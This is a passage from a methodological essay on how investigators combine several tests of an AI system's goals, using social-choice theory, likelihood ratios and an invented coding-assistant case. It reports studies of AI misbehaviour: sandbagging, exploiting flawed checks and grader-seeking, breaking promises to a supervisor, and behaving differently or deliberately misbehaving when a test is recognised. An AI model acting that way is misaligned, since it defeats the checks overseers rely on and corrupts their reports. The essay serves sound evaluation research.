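All these works combine rankings of models or answers, and none applies the theorem to goal hypotheses. The mathematics would be the same, but the reasons for accepting the theorem's conditions would differ, as they do between combining voters' rankings and combining rankings from different methods.

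### Do tests of goals meet the theorem's conditions?

There are usually at least three hypotheses about a system's goals. Singh and colleagues, for example, listed five possible motives for Kimi K2.5's warnings. But a developer may need to decide only between two. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knows that it is violating the user's intent and goes ahead, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising. A simple filter that blocks destructive actions may be enough for a confused system, but a system that means to subvert its developer would get around it. With only these two hypotheses, majority rule meets every condition, but the developer doesn't learn whether a misaligned system is seeking scores or approval.

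The theorem also requires every test to rank every pair of hypotheses, but many tests compare only two hypotheses. For example, telling Gemini that shutdown takes priority distinguishes self-preservation from finishing the task, but to rank approval-seeking too, someone must judge what an approval-seeking model would have done. Begun's complaint about influenza studies applies here too, because much of the work is extracting a ranking from the result.

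Unrestricted domain is harder to reject for goals than for percentages, because goals do not lie on a line and the Kimi K2.5 profile came close to a cycle. Some tests do rule out some profiles. If the person who reads the coding assistant's report also sets its score, a test in that setting will always tie score-seeking with approval-seeking. If a panel combines this test with one other test, which can return any ranking, a rule can meet the remaining conditions. The rule always ranks score-seeking above approval-seeking, ranks doing the task above score-seeking only if both tests do, and ranks doing the task below approval-seeking only if both tests do. But nobody would want a rule that ranks score-seeking above approval-seeking even when the only test that can separate them ranks them the other way. If the rule has to treat all the hypotheses alike, one of the two tests is again a dictator.

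Independence has the same weakness here as it had with the blue cheese model. If a model's account of itself ranks obedience to a non-existent "Omega Protocol" first, the rest of its ranking deserves less trust, but independence prevents the aggregation rule from taking this into account.

Investigators might also accept a dictator, meaning one kind of evidence that overrides the others. Singh and colleagues call editing the prompt or environment by far their most effective way of checking a hypothesis, so a team could let those experiments decide and use the model's stated reasons only to break ties. In the Kimi K2.5 case, the edits aimed at the three motives would give the same ranking as majority rule. But Singh and colleagues also point out that an edit may change more than intended, so the argument for strict priority is weaker than it is for an ideal medical trial.

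### Are the tests independent of one another?

The theorem holds whether or not the tests are independent given each hypothesis, but dependence affects how strong the evidence from their agreement is. *Model Incrimination* says that investigators cannot directly check a model's motives, so it takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. That standard is hard to meet. In the Kimi K2.5 case, one AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged both whether the email contained a warning and which motives its author had stated. The investigators also listed possible motives by reading the model's reasoning, so their later experiments could easily have missed a motive that the reasoning never mentioned.

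Sometimes most of the support for a conclusion comes from one of several lines of evidence. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers three independent lines of evidence that models that deliberately do badly on a test are protecting their abilities, not just following an instruction to score low. First, 99.3% of the deliberately poor answers came with reasoning about self-preservation. Second, a milder prompt, which said that accuracy above 50% would trigger "unlearning", had no effect. But that prompt also gives a self-preserving model a reason to do badly, so its failure counts against both hypotheses. Third, models announced they would do badly and then often failed to do so on knowledge questions, but a model following an instruction could fail in the same way. Most of the support therefore comes from the stated reasoning.

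### Tests that the system recognises

A system that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. If several tests look alike, it may recognise them all, and then their results have a common cause.

Suppose a score-seeking system has a 50% chance of recognising a batch of tests. If it does, it behaves perfectly throughout. If it does not, it cheats in each test with a probability of 60%. A system that is simply doing its task never cheats. The score-seeker passes any single test with a probability of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, so one clean result favours doing the task by a ratio of 1.4. If the tests were independent, three clean results would favour it by $1/0.7^3$, or about 2.9. Because the score-seeker recognises either all of them or none, the ratio for $n$ clean results is instead

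$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^{\,n}}$$

This is 1.9 for three tests, and it never exceeds 2 however many tests the investigators run.

If a system can recognise tests, their results can together support a hypothesis that each result alone counts against. Suppose a system doing its task makes occasional honest mistakes and passes each test with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. A score-seeker has a 90% chance of recognising the batch and passing every test, and otherwise fails them all. Each pass alone favours the hypothesis that the system is doing its task, by 0.95 to 0.90. But ten passes have a probability of 0.60 if the system is doing its task and 0.90 if it is seeking a score, so together they favour score-seeking by 1.5 to 1, the same kind of reversal as with the two doctors' reports.

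Recognising a test can also make a model behave badly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions "reverse eval awareness" in Gemini models, which sometimes notice that a test is designed to detect a particular bad action and take that action on purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. So even when several tests all seem to show a harmful goal, the model may only have been playing along each time.

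Measured effects have so far been modest. *Propensity Inference* examined a label for private reasoning that is common in tests of AI behaviour. The label slightly changed behaviour among the most capable quarter of the paper's models. Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and warned investors about as often in those runs as in the others. Singh and colleagues infer that it noticed the artificial setting without adjusting to it. The comparison can't detect cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, because those runs would count as unaware.

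This limited what investigators could conclude from a test of Kimi K2 Thinking. After the model had worked around the error check, they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had done wrong might have chosen a narrow review more often, but Kimi K2 Thinking never did. They found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but allow that the model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up its work. Repeating the test in the same format would not separate these explanations. A test that the model could not easily tell from ordinary work would be more useful, even if it produced only one more ranking.

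## Combining three tests of one AI system's goals: a worked case

The coding assistant discussed earlier makes repairs that pass every check and writes reports that please the reader. It might aim to do the task (T), to get a high score (S) or to win the reader's approval (A). Suppose investigators run three tests on it. The case and all its numbers are invented.

In the first test, the reader mentions being fond of a function that needs repair, and the assistant rewrites it completely. In the second, one of the automatic checks has a flaw, and the assistant's code passes by exploiting it. In the third, the investigators switch off the scoring, and the assistant writes a longer report than usual. The table gives the likelihood of each result under each hypothesis.

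| Test | T | S | A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrites the reader's favourite function | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | T, S, A |
| 2. Exploits the flawed check | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | S, A, T |
| 3. Writes a longer report | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A, T, S |
| Product | 0.0175 | 0.0720 | 0.0120 | |
| Probability after all three tests | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.12 | |

The last row assumes that the three hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, that no others are possible, and that the tests are independent given each hypothesis. Each probability is then that hypothesis's product divided by the sum of the three products, 0.1015.

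### The same rankings, the opposite conclusion

Majorities of the tests rank T above S, S above A, and A above T, which is the familiar cycle. Any rule that treats all tests alike and all hypotheses alike must either declare a three-way tie or return no ranking. This is because renaming T as S, S as A, and A as T only changes which test gives which ranking, so any ranking the rule returns must put T, S and A in the same place.

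The likelihoods break the tie clearly in favour of S. Tests 1 and 3 favour T over S, but only by ratios of 1.25 and 1.17, while test 2 favours S over T by a ratio of 6.

Suppose the investigators had designed the first two tests differently, and the assistant behaved exactly as before. In test 1, only a complete rewrite would work properly, but the checks deduct points for it, so a score-seeker would seldom do it. In test 2, the flaw is hard to notice, so an assistant that exploits it has probably done so by accident.

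| Test | T | S | A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | T, S, A |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | S, A, T |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A, T, S |
| Product | 0.0945 | 0.0240 | 0.0140 | |
| Probability after all three tests | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 | |

The rankings are unchanged, but the odds between S and T have reversed, from about four to one for S to about four to one for T. A could also be the most probable under the same rankings. If tests 1 and 2 had their original likelihoods and test 3 had 0.10, 0.05 and 0.90, A would have a probability of 61%. A rule that receives only the rankings must return the same verdict in all three cases, and a tie would describe none of them well.

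The figures also depend on the priors. A developer who began with 80% for T and 10% for each of the others would still have T at about 63% after the first set of results, although the evidence favours S. The list of hypotheses matters too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives close to score-seeking, including a wish to be deployed whatever the score. Adding one of these would not change the ratios between the three existing probabilities, but it would lower all three unless the new hypothesis ruled out the results.

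### Discounting the second test

In the first version, the verdict depends heavily on test 2. Suppose the investigators suspect that its likelihoods overstate the evidence. Statisticians sometimes discount a source of evidence by raising its likelihoods to a power between 0 and 1. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2023) does this when adding observational data to a randomised trial. The trial keeps its full weight, and the observational data get full weight at an exponent of 1 and none at 0.

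If $\eta$ is the exponent for test 2, the product for each hypothesis becomes:

$$p(e_1 \mid H) \times p(e_2 \mid H)^{\eta} \times p(e_3 \mid H)$$

| Exponent for test 2 | T | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

With an exponent of 0.1, T comes first. T and S switch places at an exponent of about 0.21, where test 2's discounted ratio in favour of S equals the other two tests' combined ratio of 1.46 in favour of T. The second version is just as sensitive to test 1. If test 1's likelihoods are raised to the power 0.1, A comes first, with 35%.

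An exponent multiplies a test's log-likelihoods, so investigators who know nothing about the exponents for their tests again face unknown multipliers, which leave only rankings. To get more than rankings, they need a way to choose the exponents. They can't pick the exponent that makes the results look most probable, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a smaller power makes it larger, so the best exponent would always be 0. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) holds that ordinary Bayesian updating should not set the exponent, because the exponent is meant to correct that updating when the model is wrong. It recommends an outside criterion, such as how well the model predicts new data. Lin and colleagues likewise choose the exponent that promises the best predictions, but they have many patients and a trial they trust, whereas the investigators have three results and no test that everyone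 accepts as a standard.

When a doubt about a test has a definite cause, investigators can put it into the likelihoods instead of using an exponent. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that the assistant recognised test 2 as a test and treated the flaw as a puzzle, in which case it would exploit the flaw 90% of the time whatever its goal. Test 2's likelihoods become 0.58 for T, 0.78 for S and 0.66 for A, and T then leads S by 46% to 42%. This seems better than an exponent of 0.1, which nobody can observe, because people can argue about the chance that a system recognised a test, and perhaps measure it.

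### Learning likelihoods from models with planted goals

Researchers can estimate likelihoods as well as error rates by testing models whose goals they have set on purpose. If 60 out of 100 different score-seeking models exploited the flawed check, that would support the figure of 0.60. A hundred runs of one such model would be weaker evidence, because they might show only how that model behaves.

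In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built three models that come close to this. They trained one copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please users, one to please the automatic grader that scores a model's work, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The first resembles approval-seeking and the second score-seeking. To test a model, they trained two copies of it on different sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. In the other, these preferences were reversed. If both copies follow the grader's preference, that is evidence of score-seeking.

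The test identified the planted goal of all three models on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on average. A ranking based on those results would have put S above A, even though the model was trained to have something like goal A. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the training was at fault, not the test. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had moved it towards users without fully overcoming that preference.

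That explanation is plausible, but it means the result depends on where a model started as well as on its goal. With a real system, investigators may be able to compare versions from different stages of training. Højmark and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. When the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, a late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor in 87% of runs. When they implied that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke the promise in 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that the model became more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. To turn it into a likelihood ratio, investigators would also need to know how often a system that simply does its task would show a gap as large as 78 points.

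The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a test finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a military subject came up. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Tools that read the models' activations still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and which training method made it easiest to find depended on the quirk and the tool. The study planted quirks rather than goals, in models far smaller than the systems developers worry about most, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But it gives a good reason not to assume that a test's success rate on one model will hold for another.

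Success in AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviours, also depended on the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an AI investigator using ordinary chat identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When they also gave it summaries from an automated auditing tool, the figures were 37 and 41. A single success rate for each test would therefore be misleading. These rates also aren't likelihoods, because the investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The three-test calculation requires how often a test gives each result under each hypothesis, including how often it points to the wrong one.

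Better planted models might narrow the gap. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training them to meet several criteria at once and checking whether their activations and written reasoning look natural. But Højmark and colleagues warn that the training they used may have instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A model that has learned to imitate score-seeking may exploit a flawed check more readily than one that began seeking scores during ordinary training and has also learned when to be careful.

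### Asking what each hypothesis predicts

Investigators can also work out likelihoods from the hypotheses by writing down, before each test, how probable each result would be if each hypothesis were true. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses this approach for a robot that must infer a person's goal. People can pursue the same goal in different ways, so the robot averages the likelihood of an action over several strategies for each goal.

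Test 2's likelihood of 0.60 for S could be an average over reckless and cautious score-seekers. If reckless ones would exploit the flaw 90% of the time and cautious ones 30%, and the two are equally common, the average is 0.60. If only one score-seeker in ten is reckless, the average falls to 0.36, and the probability of S after all three tests falls from 71% to 59%. If a system keeps the same strategy throughout, the tests are independent only given that strategy, so investigators should multiply the likelihoods for each strategy before averaging.

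Situations are most useful when different goals require different actions, but such situations can be hard to create. Højmark and colleagues first told models about only one party's preferences. But a model that wants to serve users might adopt the grader's preferred style because it infers that users want it too. It would then behave the same way as a model that seeks a high score, so the later version gave the two parties conflicting preferences.

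Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated setting. In theory, a system that cares only about its current reward would set that reward to the maximum. But it might not believe the offer, and nobody knows how likely it is to believe it. Suppose it has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 of believing the offer, and accepts if and only if it does, while a system that does its task always declines. A refusal then has a likelihood of 1 under T and between 0.2 and 0.8 under S, so it favours T by a ratio between 1.25 and 5.

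Investigators who cannot agree on numbers could ask a language model for them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a model estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and then applies Bayes' rule. Its hypotheses are about which restaurants someone prefers. For an AI system's goals, nobody would have checked the estimates against known cases, and if one model supplied them for all three tests, the same mistake could affect every test.

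### What to report when the likelihoods are uncertain

A single likelihood ratio does not show the choices behind it. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) object to forensic experts giving courts a likelihood ratio without its uncertainty. They propose setting out the assumptions an analyst could reasonably make and showing how the ratio changes as those assumptions change. Investigators of an AI system could do the same.

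In the first version of the case, suppose the investigators trust tests 1 and 3 but have no idea how much to discount test 2. They can report the results for exponents from 0 to 1. The probability of S then ranges from 36% to 71% and T from 17% to 52%, while A stays at 12% or 13%. They should add that whether S or T is more probable depends on test 2, so that the developer knows which test to improve.

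These ranges also support a partial ranking. The combined evidence favours S over A by a factor of 3 to 6, and T over A by a factor of about 1.5 to 4.4. A therefore comes last whatever the exponent, while T and S remain unranked against each other. This is more informative than the three-way tie.

The report should include the less probable hypotheses as well as the leading one. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) encourages climate scientists to report unlikely outcomes because some of them would have severe consequences. With an exponent of 0.1, T is the most probable hypothesis at 48%, but there is a 52% chance that the assistant is seeking either scores or approval. A developer who saw only that T came first might deploy a system that was more likely than not to have one of the other goals.

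If the investigators can agree only on limits for each likelihood ratio, they can multiply the limits and report the resulting range. Earlier IPCC guidance allows authors to give a range, or just an order of magnitude if they know less, provided they explain its basis. It also says that an order of magnitude should hold up under reasonable changes to the assumptions. The comparison of T with S fails that requirement if the exponent for test 2 could be anything from 0 to 1, because the evidence supports T at some values and S at others.

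If the investigators have only the three rankings, they cannot rank any pair of hypotheses, because the tests disagree about every pair. They should report this disagreement rather than a tie, which would mean that the evidence supports the hypotheses equally. Here nobody knows which hypothesis it supports most. Their report should describe what the assistant did in each test, who judged how well each hypothesis explained it, and which judgements were close. They might explain that the assistant overrode the reader's wishes, which counts against approval-seeking, but also exploited a flawed check, which counts against simply doing the task.

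The developer can use that description without a combined verdict. It could run another test with a flaw that an honest assistant would be very unlikely to exploit by accident. In the meantime, it could have someone review the code using checks the assistant cannot see.
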